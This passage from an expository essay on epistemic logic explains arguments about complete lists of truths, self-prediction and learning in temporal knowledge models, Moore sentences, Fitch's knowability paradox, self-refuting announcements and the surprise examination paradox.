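On this account, Fodor is right that every hypothesis is available in the latent sense, but the learner may never have thought of some of them. In an earlier tutorial on the same models, Perfors (2010) adds that a set of latent hypotheses can exist without anyone writing them all out, as long as a procedure defines the set.

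The same distinction applies to the list of theorems. Suppose a program checks every string that could be a proof from certain true axioms and prints the conclusion of each valid proof. Everything it prints will be true, and it will eventually print any theorem of those axioms. In one sense, a person who owns this program already has a complete and correct list of those theorems. But the program will never finish, and its owner cannot learn from it that N is composite until it prints that conclusion. Step 5 follows only if the agent has the entries themselves, not just a procedure for producing them.

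### Is there a list of all truths?

If there were no limit to what an agent could come to know, its complete list would have to include every truth, and Grim argues that no set can do this. His argument relies on Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets (collections formed from its members) than members. For example, a set with two members has four subsets: the empty set, two sets with one member each, and the whole set.

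For infinite sets, the theorem needs a more general proof. Suppose someone claims to have paired every subset of a set with a different member of that set. Let D be the subset containing exactly the members that do not belong to their own partner. If D had a partner d, then d would belong to D if and only if it did not belong to D, which is impossible, so D has no partner. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case to contradict whatever result a proposed procedure gives for it.

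Suppose that there is a set T of all truths, and choose any truth t from it. For each subset of T, it is either true that t belongs to that subset or true that it does not. Different subsets give different truths, so there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T. But T has more subsets than members, so it leaves out some truths, which contradicts the assumption that it contains them all.

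For example, suppose T contains only two truths, "the coin landed heads" and "N is composite", and let t be the first. T has four subsets, and t belongs to two of them and not to the other two. That gives four truths about where t belongs, so T must leave out at least two of them.

Grim concludes that knowledge has no maximum, just as there is no largest whole number. He presents the argument as a suggestion rather than a proof, and concludes only that omniscience is impossible within "any logic we have". The argument also seems to apply to a list of all necessary truths. Philosophers usually treat facts about set membership as necessary, so the truths Grim adds would belong on that list too.

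Now suppose that an agent can know only what finite sentences of one language can express, and that each sentence has a fixed meaning. Those sentences form a set, and so do the ones the agent could come to know. Grim's argument implies that there are truths outside this set, and he argues separately that no language that can describe its own predicates can express every truth. But if the agent could never come to know the missing truths, they don't belong on its list. So the argument rules out a list of all truths, but not a complete list of what this kind of agent could come to know.

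Alvin Plantinga questioned whether omniscience requires a set of all truths. In *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993), an exchange of letters with Grim, he accepted that there is probably no such set. But he argued that we can say every proposition is either true or not true even if there is no set of all propositions, and he asked why a being could not, in the same way, know every true proposition.

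Grim replied that logicians have no account of "every" that doesn't use sets. He also gave a version of his argument that uses properties. Suppose a certain property belongs to all truths, and someone pairs these truths with properties. The property of being a truth that lacks the property it is paired with then leads to the same contradiction as D. Grim concluded that there are more truths than the original property covers.

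Plantinga refused to assume that there is always a property of this kind. A similar assumption leads to a contradiction, because the property of not applying to itself would apply to itself if and only if it did not. He would rather give up the assumption than stop making claims about all propositions. Grim agreed that the assumption was not obvious as Plantinga had put it, but thought this was mostly because Plantinga had stated the argument so technically.

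Plantinga's reply is a good defence of omniscience, since it is hard to state the laws of logic without making claims about all propositions. It gives less support to the idea of a complete list. A list has separate entries, which makes it much more like a set than a property, and Plantinga agreed with Grim that there is no set of all truths. If Plantinga is right, a being could know every truth even though there is no list of them all.

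Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, goes further and calls Grim's argument self-referentially incoherent. Grim had already considered a similar difficulty, that the argument seems to make claims about all propositions in order to show that nobody can make such claims. He thought he could avoid it by only mentioning these claims, in quotation marks.

Other critics doubt that we can count truths in the way the argument requires. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that "truth" and "proposition" are not proper sortals. A proper sortal, such as "coin", tells us what counts as one thing of its kind. Catterson infers that knowledge could be complete even if there is no set of truths. Beall, in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, also warns that counting truths is not always easy, and discusses a view of propositions that implies logical omniscience.

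On the best-known view of this kind, which Robert Stalnaker has defended, two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Since necessary truths are true in all possible situations, there is only one necessarily true proposition. Grim's truths about where t belongs would then be a single truth, and his argument would fail. But the list of necessary truths would also have only one entry, and anyone who knew that 1 + 1 = 2 would know that N is composite. Anyone who thinks that Cole discovered something about N will probably reject the view for this reason.

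### Facts about the holder of the list

A complete list may also have to include facts about the agent that holds it. Grim reports an argument from J. H. Sobel that applies to any being, omniscient or not, that knows itself extremely well. Suppose a being knows, of every set of things it knows, that it knows everything in the set. It then knows a separate truth about each subset of the set of everything it knows. But a set has more subsets than members, so the being would know more truths than there are in the set of everything it knows, which is impossible, so no such being can exist.

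This kind of self-knowledge is demanding even when the list is finite. A list with three entries has eight subsets. If the agent adds a new entry about each subset, the list has eleven entries and 2,048 subsets, so more subsets lack an entry than before.

Most agents don't need separate knowledge about every subset of the list. A single entry, "I know everything on this list", covers every subset, and the agent can work out what this implies about a particular subset if the question comes up. Sobel's argument excludes an agent that already has a separate piece of knowledge about every subset, but not one that knows only the general fact.

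Reading the list can also change what belongs on it. Suppose a list of Friday's discoveries includes "the agent will first find out on Friday that the coin landed heads". If the agent reads this on Thursday and knows the list is reliable, it finds out a day early, so the entry is false, but "the agent will know on Friday that the coin landed heads" remains true. Whoever writes the list therefore has to allow for what the agent will learn by reading it, and leave out any entry that reading it would make false.

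## Full self-prediction means no learning

An agent that knows it has a correct list of everything it will know on Friday has full self-prediction, and it seems obvious that the agent will learn nothing that day. To prove this, we need a model of knowledge that includes time, because learning is a change in what an agent knows over time. The model of Zoe and the yard describes only one moment.

*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, 2018) uses a model that works equally well for networks of computers exchanging messages and for a person looking at a coin.

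### Runs and local states

A run is a complete course of events, starting at time 0 and continuing forever in steps. A point is one moment in one run. The agent's local state at a point is all the information it has then. The environment's state is everything else, such as whether a hidden coin is lying heads or tails up.

The covered coin needs only two runs. In run H the coin landed heads, and in run T it landed tails. Time 0 is Thursday and time 1 is Friday, when the agent lifts the cup. The agent's local states are:

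| | Time 0 | Time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Run H | "Thursday, cup on" | "Friday, heads showing" |
| Run T | "Thursday, cup on" | "Friday, tails showing" |

After Friday, only the date changes.

The agent knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point where it has the same local state. To check whether ○φ is true at a point, we look one step ahead in the same run. Let p again be "the coin landed heads". We can now work out what the agent knows on Thursday:

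- On Friday in run H, the agent sees heads. It has this local state nowhere else, so Kp is true. On Friday in run T, K¬p is true in the same way.
- Kp ∨ K¬p is therefore true on Friday in both runs, so ○(Kp ∨ K¬p) is true on Thursday in both runs. The agent has its Thursday local state only at these two points, so K○(Kp ∨ K¬p) is true on Thursday.
- ○Kp is true on Thursday in run H but false on Thursday in run T. The agent cannot tell these two points apart, so K○Kp is false. K○K¬p is false too, because ○K¬p is false on Thursday in run H.

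On Thursday, then, the agent knows that it will know whether the coin landed heads, but it doesn't know which answer it will get.

The more modest prediction also depends on which runs are possible. Suppose the agent is not sure that anyone will let it lift the cup. We then need two more runs in which the cup stays on, one for each result. On Thursday the agent has the same local state in all four runs, and in two of them it still won't know the result on Friday. So K○(Kp ∨ K¬p) is also false on Thursday.

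### Never forgetting and never learning

Halpern and colleagues call a system of runs synchronous if the agent always knows the time, so it never has the same local state at two different times. The coin model is synchronous because each local state includes the date.

An agent has perfect recall if its local state records everything it has been through. More exactly, whenever it has the same local state at two points, it went through the same sequence of local states to reach each of them, ignoring immediate repetitions. For example, the sequence a, a, b, a, a counts as a, b, a. Once an agent with perfect recall can rule out a run, it can always rule out that run later.

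An agent with perfect recall can still lose some knowledge. Witzel (2018), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators in S5 and sub-S5*, points out that an agent that learns p must stop knowing that it doesn't know p, because it now knows p. The agent keeps the information it once had and can still use it to reason about the present.

The "no learning" condition is perfect recall with past and future swapped. An agent does not learn if, whenever it has the same local state at two points, it will go through the same sequence of local states after each of them, so if it cannot tell two runs apart now, it never will. The agent in the coin model does learn, because its local states are the same in both runs on Thursday and different on Friday.

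The idea goes back to work by Richard Ladner and John Reif on blindfold games, in which the players observe nothing. But according to *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024), an agent that does not learn need not be blindfolded. It can notice changes, as long as they do not help it distinguish runs it could not distinguish before.

For example, suppose that the cup stays on and an alarm rings on Friday in both runs. When the agent hears the alarm, it comes to know that the alarm is ringing. It did not know this on Thursday, when the alarm was silent, but it did know that the alarm would be ringing at the next moment, so hearing it rules nothing out. Likewise, an agent with a clock comes to know that it is now Friday, and this does not count as learning in the model.

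### An axiom for each property

Halpern and colleagues begin with separate axioms for knowledge and time. The axioms for knowledge include factivity (Kφ → φ), positive introspection (Kφ → KKφ) and negative introspection (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ). Together, the two introspection principles mean that an agent always knows whether it knows something. The agent also knows everything that follows from what it knows, and every formula that the axioms prove.

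If we assume nothing more about the agent, no further axioms are needed, and there is no special connection between what it knows now and what it will know next. Synchrony alone does not add one. In synchronous systems, perfect recall and no learning each add a single axiom:

- Perfect recall: K○φ → ○Kφ. If the agent knows that φ will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment it will know φ.
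- No learning: ○Kφ → K○φ. If the agent will know φ at the next moment, then it already knows that φ will be true at the next moment.

The perfect-recall axiom is true in the coin model. On Thursday the agent knows that the cup will be off on Friday, and on Friday it knows that the cup is off. The no-learning axiom is false in the model because, in run H, the agent will know on Friday that the coin landed heads, but on Thursday it does not know that "the coin landed heads" will be true on Friday.

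The no-learning axiom is true for a synchronous agent that does not learn. Suppose that the agent will know φ at the next moment. Since it does not learn, if it cannot rule out a run now, it will not be able to rule out that run at the next moment either. But it will know φ by then, so φ must be true at that moment in every such run. The agent therefore already knows that φ will be true.

Halpern and colleagues prove that these axioms are sound and complete for synchronous systems with perfect recall, with no learning, and with both. This means that the axioms for each class of systems prove exactly the formulas that are true at every point in every system of that class. In a system with both properties, K○φ and ○Kφ are equivalent.

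Soundness also lets us use the coin model to show that some arguments cannot work. Someone might try to prove that an agent that knows it will know whether p must also know which answer it will get:

K○(Kp ∨ K¬p) → (K○Kp ∨ K○K¬p)

This formula is false on Thursday in the coin model, which is synchronous and has perfect recall. So nobody can derive it from the axioms for such agents.

Some logicians have found the no-learning axiom odd as a general principle about knowledge. In *Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic*, Bucheli (2015) considers a version for a logic in which formulas also record an agent's evidence. There, if the agent will have evidence for φ tomorrow, it can turn that into evidence today that φ will be true tomorrow. Bucheli calls the principle less plausible than its counterpart for perfect recall because it implies "some form of premonition". *Linear Temporal Justification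 Logics with Past Operators* (2018) similarly describes the agent as predicting its future evidence. In the coin example, seeing heads on Friday would have to give the agent a reason on Thursday to believe heads. This can only happen if Friday's evidence adds nothing to Thursday's.

### Proving the equivalence

Self-prediction is equivalent to no learning for synchronous agents. The proof below uses only the axioms and rules of Halpern and colleagues, but it does not come from them.

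We can write full self-prediction as ○Kφ → K○Kφ, for every φ. The no-learning axiom follows from it in a few steps:

1. ○Kφ → K○Kφ. This is full self-prediction.
2. Kφ → φ. This is factivity.
3. ○Kφ → ○φ. Factivity is true at every moment, including the next one.
4. K○Kφ → K○φ. The agent knows line 3 and draws the consequence.
5. ○Kφ → K○φ. This follows from lines 1 and 4.

To go the other way, we start from the no-learning axiom, which is true whatever formula we put in it:

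1. ○KKφ → K○Kφ. This is the no-learning axiom with Kφ in place of φ.
2. Kφ → KKφ. This is positive introspection.
3. ○Kφ → ○KKφ. Positive introspection is also true at the next moment.
4. ○Kφ → K○Kφ. This follows from lines 3 and 1.

Only the second derivation uses positive introspection. Someone who thinks people can know things without knowing that they know them could therefore reject it and still accept that full self-prediction rules out learning. To reject the first, they would have to deny factivity or deny that the agent can use it to reason about its own future.

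Line 4 of the first derivation, K○Kφ → K○φ, holds for every agent in these models, including one that learns a great deal, so it does not depend on full self-prediction. It formalizes the earlier argument that an agent cannot foresee knowing that the coin landed heads without already knowing that it did.

In the second derivation, we have to apply the no-learning axiom to Kφ and not just to φ, because the axiom can hold for φ without holding for Kφ. Suppose an agent looked under the cup on Thursday and saw heads, but then took a pill that might erase the memory overnight. The pill will not work, so the agent will still know on Friday that the coin landed heads. On Thursday it already knows that "the coin landed heads" will be true on Friday, so the axiom holds for that proposition. But it does not know on Thursday that it will still know the result on Friday, because for all it knows, it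 will forget. On Friday it learns that it still remembers.

An agent that does not learn can also predict its own ignorance. Substituting ¬Kφ into the no-learning axiom and applying negative introspection gives ○¬Kφ → K○¬Kφ. So if the agent will not know φ at the next moment, it already knows that it will not. Predicting ignorance can be as informative as predicting an answer. If an agent knew on Thursday that by Friday it would find out how the coin landed but would not know that it landed tails, it could work out that the coin landed heads.

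### How little a self-predicting agent may know

Full self-prediction may sound like an extraordinary ability, but an agent can have it while knowing very little. We can change the coin model in several ways to give the agent full self-prediction:

- The cup stays on, so the agent is as ignorant on Friday as it was on Thursday.
- The agent looked under the cup before Thursday and will remember what it saw.
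- The agent looked under the cup before Thursday and is certain to have forgotten the result by Friday.

In each case, the agent knows on Thursday everything about the coin that it will know on Friday. The forgetful agent does not learn either, but it lacks perfect recall because it knows more on Thursday than it will on Friday.

A synchronous agent with perfect recall never loses the ability to tell two runs apart. If it also has full self-prediction, it does not learn, so it never becomes able to tell apart runs that it couldn't at the start. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* proves that what such an agent can rule out at any later time depends only on what it could rule out at the start and on how much time has passed.

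It is also much easier for an outsider to calculate what agents will know if they do not learn. In model checking, a computer works out whether a formula is true in a given finite model. When several synchronous agents have perfect recall and the formula concerns what they know about one another's knowledge, each extra layer of knowledge about knowledge can make the problem exponentially harder. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, attributes this to having to track sets of possibilities that the agents leave open, then sets of those sets, and so on. If the agents do not learn, the computer needs an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

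### Agents without a clock

The equivalence between full self-prediction and no learning depends on synchrony, meaning that the agent always knows what time it is. If the agent has no clock, a moment can pass unnoticed, and the two simple axioms no longer match the properties they describe.

Suppose an agent is in a windowless room and knows that a lamp outside will come on at time 1 and stay on. Nothing in the room changes, so the agent's local state is always the same. At time 0 it knows that the lamp will be on at the next moment. At time 1 it does not know that the lamp is on, because it cannot rule out that it is still time 0. It has forgotten nothing, but K○φ → ○Kφ is false.

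The no-learning axiom can fail for a similar reason. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* gives an example that we can picture as an agent waiting for a bell. The bell rings at time 1 in one run and at time 2 in the other. In both runs the agent's local state changes from "not yet" to "it has rung", and the agent never finds out which run it is in. By the definition, it does not learn. But in the run with the early bell, the agent will know at time 1 that the bell has rung, and at time 0 it does not know that the bell will have rung by then.

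For agents without a clock, Halpern and colleagues replace the no-learning axiom with a more complex one. It uses the symbol U, for "until". φ U ψ means that ψ is true now or at some later time, and that φ is true at every moment before then:

(Kφ U Kψ) → K(Kφ U Kψ)

In other words, if the agent will know φ until it knows ψ, then it already knows that this will happen. This is also self-prediction, but without dates. The agent waiting for the bell knows that it will hear it, but not when.

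Even this weaker foresight prevents the agent from finding out how the coin landed. If φ is trivially true, the axiom implies that an agent that will ever know ψ already knows that it will. By factivity, it then knows that ψ will be true at some time. How the coin landed does not change, so an agent that will ever know it landed heads must know it already.

Halpern and colleagues also note that the "until" axiom follows from ○Kφ → K○φ, although deriving it directly takes some work. Full self-prediction therefore rules out learning both for agents with a clock and for agents without one. The converse fails without a clock. An agent may learn nothing and still be unable to say what it will know at the next moment, because it cannot predict the timing.

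Perfect recall needs a more complex axiom too. Halpern and colleagues can simplify it by adding a symbol S, for "since". φ S ψ means that ψ was true at some time and φ has been true ever since:

(Kφ S Kψ) → K((Kφ) S (Kψ))

This is the "until" axiom with the past in place of the future. An agent with perfect recall knows the order of its past states of knowledge, just as an agent that does not learn knows the order of its future ones.

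### Everything and some things

All these agents are logically omniscient, so they can learn nothing by deduction. As in the model without time, they already know that N is composite. They can learn only contingent facts that differ between runs they cannot yet tell apart.

However, the proof that full self-prediction rules out learning requires much less than logical omniscience. The agent only has to infer "φ will be true" from "I will know φ". The proof therefore also applies to an agent that can make this inference but has not yet worked out whether N is prime.

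A more important limit is that full self-prediction covers everything the agent will know. In the original coin model, the agent can predict much of its Friday knowledge. It knows it will know that the cup is off, that it is Friday and that it has found out how the coin landed. It lacks full self-prediction only because it cannot predict that it will know "heads" in run H or "tails" in run T, or anything that implies one of these answers, such as "heads is showing and it is Friday".

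Any agent that learns has at least one gap of this kind, provided the language can describe its local states. Suppose the agent cannot tell two runs apart now but will be able to at the next moment. Let φ describe its local state at the next moment of the actual run. At that moment it will know φ. But φ will be false in the other run, which the agent cannot yet rule out, so it does not now know that φ will be true. By factivity, it does not now know that it will know φ either.

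The gap in an agent's self-prediction can be very small compared with what the agent does know about its future. An experimenter may know when a result will arrive, what the two possible results are and what she will conclude from each. She can even write both versions of her report in advance. She will still learn something when the result arrives, because she does not yet know which result it will be.

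## Truths that cannot be known before they are learned

An agent that learns must violate the no-learning axiom, so there is always something about its future knowledge that it cannot predict. It might try to describe what it is missing. Suppose that the covered coin did land heads, and consider this sentence on Thursday:

"The coin landed heads, and I will learn that only on Friday."

If the agent lifts the cup as planned, the sentence is true. But a short proof shows that the agent cannot know it on Thursday.

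### Moore sentences

The sentence implies that the coin landed heads and that the agent does not know this on Thursday. In symbols, this is p ∧ ¬Kp, where ∧ means "and". A sentence of this form is called a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1942 discussed how odd it would be to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did".

Suppose that the agent knows the Moore sentence about the coin:

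1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). This is the assumption.
2. Kp. Anyone who knows "A and B" knows A.
3. K¬Kp. Anyone who knows "A and B" also knows B.
4. ¬Kp. This follows from line 3 by factivity.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the assumption is false. The Moore sentence is true on Thursday, but the agent cannot know it then.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be logically omniscient, so it also applies to ordinary people doing mathematics. In 1890 it was true that 193,707,721 divides N and that nobody knew this, but nobody in 1890 could have known both facts together.

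Moore's own example is about belief, and it needs stronger assumptions because people can believe falsehoods. Someone who believes "p, and I don't believe p" believes p and also believes that they don't believe it. They are wrong about their own beliefs, but those beliefs don't yet contradict each other. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, points out that we can rule out this belief if the agent's beliefs are consistent and, whenever the agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

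The proof also allows for confidence without knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people are reluctant to say that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets, only one of which wins, knows the ticket has lost before hearing the result. If they are right, the holder can be almost certain of "my ticket lost, and I don't know it yet". Adams and Le Verrier could similarly have been confident, before Galle searched, that there was a new planet and that nobody yet knew it. So an agent can sometimes pick out a truth it has yet to learn, but only as a conjecture.

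### Knowing that there is something to learn

The agent can also know that there is such a truth without being able to say which it is. On Thursday it knows this about the coin:

"Either it landed heads and I don't know that, or it landed tails and I don't know that."

Each half is a Moore sentence, and the agent cannot know either of them. But it can know the whole, which is true in both the heads and tails possibilities. Yamada proves that an ideal agent can also believe "either p is true and I don't believe it, or q is true and I don't believe it" when p and q are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about an author who writes in a preface that the book contains a mistake. This amounts to saying that the first statement is a mistaken belief, or the second is, and so on through the book. The author can reasonably believe this without being able to point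 to a mistake.

The mathematicians of the 1880s were in this position with the factors of N. None of them could have known that any particular number was a factor nobody knew about.

An agent that cannot tell whether it is ignorant of something cannot know that it is in this position, provided that whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. The philosopher Kit Fine showed this, as Fan (2017) notes in *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident*. For example, suppose an agent knew that it could not tell whether it was ignorant of how a coin landed. If it knew how the coin landed, it would know that it knew, and so it could tell. It could therefore infer that it did not know how the coin landed. But then it could tell that it was ignorant, which contradicts the starting assumption.

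### Fitch's argument

The proof about Moore sentences causes trouble for anyone who thinks that every truth can be known. The logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. He had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom Joe Salerno later identified from archives as Alonzo Church. Here K means that someone knows something at some time, and ◇ again means "it is possible that":

1. φ → ◇Kφ. This is the claim that every truth can be known.
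2. (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). This applies line 1 to a Moore sentence.
3. ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Nobody can know a Moore sentence of this kind, because anyone who knew it would know p and would also know that nobody ever knows p.
4. ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. p → Kp. If p is true, someone knows it at some time.

Since p could be any sentence, if every truth can be known, then every truth is known by someone at some time. Yet there seem to be many truths that nobody ever knows. If someone melts the coin before anyone looks under the cup, people may never find out how it landed.

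The simplest reply is to accept that there are truths nobody can know, as Timothy Williamson does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doesn't consider the argument a paradox because he thinks it causes trouble for certain philosophical theories but does not conflict with common sense. These theories include verificationism, which ties truth to the possibility of verifying it, and Immanuel Kant's view that all empirical propositions are knowable. Others accept the conclusion but still find it strange that so little logic can establish it. Someone who believes in an omniscient being can avoid the conclusion by denying that there are any unknown truths.

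Van Benthem says in *What One May Come to Know* that most other replies weaken either the logic or the claim that every truth can be known. He compares weakening the logic to turning down the radio to avoid bad news, which means missing the good news too. For example, logicians who reject the rule that "not not-q" implies q can reject the step from line 4 to line 5. But they are still left with line 4, which denies that p is both true and unknown, and that denial is hard to accept in the case of the melted coin.

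Neil Tennant proposed instead to restrict the claim to propositions that someone could know without contradiction. This excludes Moore sentences and so blocks line 2. Van Benthem finds Tennant's case for the restriction persuasive, but he shows that an agent still cannot come to know some of the remaining truths. This is because learning changes what the agent knows, which can change whether a sentence about the agent's knowledge is true.

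### Announcements that make themselves false

In van Benthem's account, the simplest way to learn something is to hear a truthful announcement, which deletes every possibility in which the announced sentence was false. Suppose the coin landed heads, but the agent at first considers both heads and tails possible. On Thursday, a friend who has seen the coin speaks to the agent, who knows the friend is reliable.

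| What the friend announces | Where it is true beforehand | What the agent leaves open afterwards | Is it still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The coin landed heads" | Heads | Heads | Yes |
| "The coin landed heads, and you don't know it" | Heads | Heads | No |
| "You don't know how the coin landed" | Heads and tails | Heads and tails | Yes |

A sentence is successful if it always remains true after being truthfully announced, and self-refuting if truthfully announcing it always makes it false. "The coin landed heads" is successful. The Moore sentence is self-refuting because it can be true only while the agent considers tails possible, and announcing it rules out tails.

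Van Benthem's objection to Tennant uses a more complicated sentence:

"Either the coin landed heads and I don't know it, or I know that it landed tails."

This sentence meets Tennant's condition because an agent can know it without contradiction, since anyone who knows that the coin landed tails can infer it. But suppose that the coin landed heads and the agent has not looked. The sentence is true because its first half is true, but the agent does not know it, because it would be false if the coin had landed tails, and the agent cannot rule that out. If the agent then learns that the coin landed heads, the first half becomes false and the second half remains false. No truthful information could bring this agent to know the sentence, although it is true and other agents could know it in other circumstances.

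Van Benthem calls a sentence learnable if, whenever it is true, some truthful announcement would bring the agent to know it. For a single ideal agent, a mechanical procedure can test whether a sentence is learnable. Each sentence mentions only finitely many basic propositions, so the procedure has only finitely many different models to check. Van Benthem would rather study which truths can be learned, and how, than try to save the claim that all truths can be known. He also points out that announcements of ignorance can be very useful.

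In his example, two of three children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is dirty and asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is dirty. All three truthfully answer no. If only one child were dirty, that child would have seen two clean foreheads and answered yes, so at least two must be dirty. Each dirty child sees only one other dirty child, and can now work out that they must be dirty too. The children's answers were true when they gave them, but hearing those answers gave two of the children the knowledge they lacked.

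### What an ideal knower can never know

The Moore sentence is the standard example of a self-refuting sentence. Holliday and Icard prove in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* that, for a single ideal knower, every self-refuting sentence works the same way. Their ideal knower is logically omniscient and obeys the logic S5, which combines factivity with both introspection principles.

Any sentence about what such an agent knows is equivalent to a list of alternatives joined by "or", each combining plain facts with claims about what the agent knows and what it leaves open. Holliday and Icard prove that if a consistent sentence is self-refuting, each alternative that could be true has the same flaw as a Moore sentence. It includes some facts and a claim that the agent leaves open a possibility that conflicts with those facts, given what the agent knows. Once the agent learns the facts, it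 can no longer leave that possibility open.

Other sentences become false only in some circumstances. Suppose the friend says "The coin landed heads, and for all you know I lost my bet". If the agent knows that the friend bet on heads, it can infer that the friend won, so the second part becomes false. If the agent doesn't know which side the friend bet on, the sentence remains true. Holliday and Icard prove that whenever an announcement makes itself false for an ideal knower, the cause is some version of this conflict between what the sentence tells the agent and what it says the agent doesn't know.

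This second result depends on negative introspection, the principle that agents know when they don't know something. Suppose the agent would have known if the coin had landed tails. In fact it landed heads, and the agent considers both results possible without realising that it doesn't know which occurred. If the friend says "You don't know how the coin landed", the agent can rule out tails and learn that the coin landed heads. The remark then becomes false, even though it didn't mention which side was up.

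Yamada's paper, published in September 2026, connects these results with the question of which sentences an agent can know at all. For a single ideal knower, the following conditions on a sentence φ are equivalent:

- The agent can never know φ.
- φ is equivalent to its own Moore sentence, φ ∧ ¬Kφ.
- φ is always informative, meaning that whenever it is true, announcing it rules out at least one possibility.
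- φ is eventually self-refuting, meaning that whenever it is true, it becomes false if someone announces it enough times.

Holliday and Icard had already proved that such an agent can know a sentence exactly when the sentence is not eventually self-refuting, and that a sentence is always informative exactly when it is eventually self-refuting. Yamada adds the link to Moore sentences. The conditions go together because, if the agent could know φ in some situation, φ would be true in every possibility the agent left open there. Announcing φ would then delete none of these possibilities, and φ would remain true however often the friend repeated it.

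Now suppose that the agent can never know φ. Whenever φ is true, it must be false in some possibility the agent has not ruled out, so announcing φ deletes that possibility. If φ is still true afterwards, announcing it again deletes at least one more. This can happen only finitely many times, because a sentence with n basic propositions can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. A truthful announcement never deletes the actual possibility, so repeated announcements must eventually make φ false.

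A card game shows how this can take more than one announcement. A card lies face down, and the agent knows that its number is 1, 2 or 3. It is in fact 1. The friend, who has seen the card, says:

"The number is lower than the highest number you leave open."

This rules out 3. The sentence is still true, because the agent leaves open 1 and 2, so the friend can repeat it. Repeating it rules out 2, which makes the sentence false. The agent could not have known at any stage that the sentence was true, because the highest number it leaves open cannot be lower than itself.

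The equivalence makes precise the idea that nobody can know in advance what will be new to them. If a sentence is certain to be news to an ideal knower whenever it is true, that knower can never know it. One such sentence is "The coin landed heads, and the knower has not yet learned this." "The coin landed heads" alone does not qualify, because the knower might already have looked.

With two or more agents, being always informative no longer guarantees that a sentence will eventually make itself false. In a second paper, *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, Yamada (2026) constructs an infinite model of two agents who have introspection but may have false beliefs. One sentence in the model stays true after any finite number of announcements, even though every announcement could still teach someone something. Yamada also proves that when a sentence does eventually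 make itself false, a fixed number of announcements is enough in every situation.

### Knowing it afterwards

One might object that all this depends on leaving out dates. After the friend says "The coin landed heads, and you don't know it", the sentence is false, but the agent can know that it *was* true. Hintikka made this point in 1962. On Friday the agent can similarly know this:

"The coin landed heads, and on Thursday I did not know it."

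If we mark each K with its day, we can write this knowledge as K_Fri(p ∧ ¬K_Thu p). It implies that the agent knows p on Friday and did not know it on Thursday, which is ordinary learning. Likewise, Cole could know in 1903 that 193,707,721 divides N and that nobody had known this in 1890.

The objection shows that many Moore sentences are only temporarily unknowable. They are also unknowable only to particular people, since the friend can know on Thursday that the coin landed heads and that the agent does not know it. Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, calls such propositions epistemic blindspots, meaning roughly that they are consistent but certain people cannot know them at certain times. He uses them as counterexamples to two tempting principles: that I can know whatever you can know, and that if I can know something at one time, I can know it at another.

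But adding dates does not help the agent on Thursday. The original proof still works if we replace every K in it with K_Thu, so the agent cannot know on Thursday both that the coin landed heads and that it does not know this on Thursday. The objection shows only that the agent can know both facts later, not that it can know them in advance.

Adding dates does not avoid Fitch's argument either, because K in that argument already means "known at some time". Suppose the melted coin had landed heads. Then "The coin landed heads, and nobody ever knows it" would be true, and nobody could know it on any later day.

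An agent can also know a truth about a particular day in advance but be unable to know it when that day comes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has good evidence on Sunday for "This security code is 390524, but on Friday I will not believe it". On Friday, if they know what day it is, the same evidence should no longer persuade them of that statement. A well-known puzzle about tests depends on a similar loss of knowledge.

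### The surprise examination

People can often know that they will remain ignorant. On Wednesday, once the cup is over the coin, the agent can know that it still will not know the result on Thursday. A teacher who announces a surprise test also seems to give students this kind of knowledge, but this leads to a paradox.

Sorensen traces the puzzle's first appearance in philosophical print to an article by D. J. O'Connor in 1948, in which a military commander announces a blackout exercise that the participants will not be able to foresee. We can use a version with two days. On Sunday, a teacher tells her students that there will be exactly one test, on Monday or Tuesday, and that on the evening before it they will not know that it is the next day. A clever student argues as follows:

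1. If the test is on Tuesday, then on Monday evening we will know that it did not take place on Monday. We will therefore know that it is on Tuesday, and it will not be a surprise. So the test cannot be on Tuesday.
2. That leaves Monday. But we can work this out on Sunday, so a test on Monday would not be a surprise either.
3. Therefore, the teacher cannot give a surprise test.

The teacher gives the test on Monday, and the students are surprised. The same elimination seems to work for any number of days, because each day becomes the last possible one once the students rule out the days after it. O'Connor accepted the equivalent argument about the blackout. But students who accept that a surprise test is impossible will not expect one on Monday, so the teacher can easily surprise them.

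In a one-day version of the surprise test, the teacher says, "There will be a test tomorrow, and you don't know it". This is a Moore sentence about the students. The teacher may be right, but the students cannot know that she is. Quine made a similar point about a judge who tells a prisoner that he will be hanged at noon the next day and will not know the date beforehand. The prisoner does not know whether the hanging will take place, so the judge's statement may still come true.

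In the two-day version, if there has been no test by Monday evening, the announcement becomes a Moore sentence, because it then implies that the test is on Tuesday and that the students don't know this. Sorensen therefore argues that the students can know on Sunday that the announcement is true but could not still know it on that Monday evening. Step 1 assumes that they would still know it. Without that assumption, they cannot rule out Tuesday, so a test on Monday would also be a surprise.

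On Sunday, the students would know that either the test is on Monday and they don't know that on Sunday, or it is on Tuesday and they won't know that on Monday. Like the agent with the coin, they can know this without knowing which half is true.

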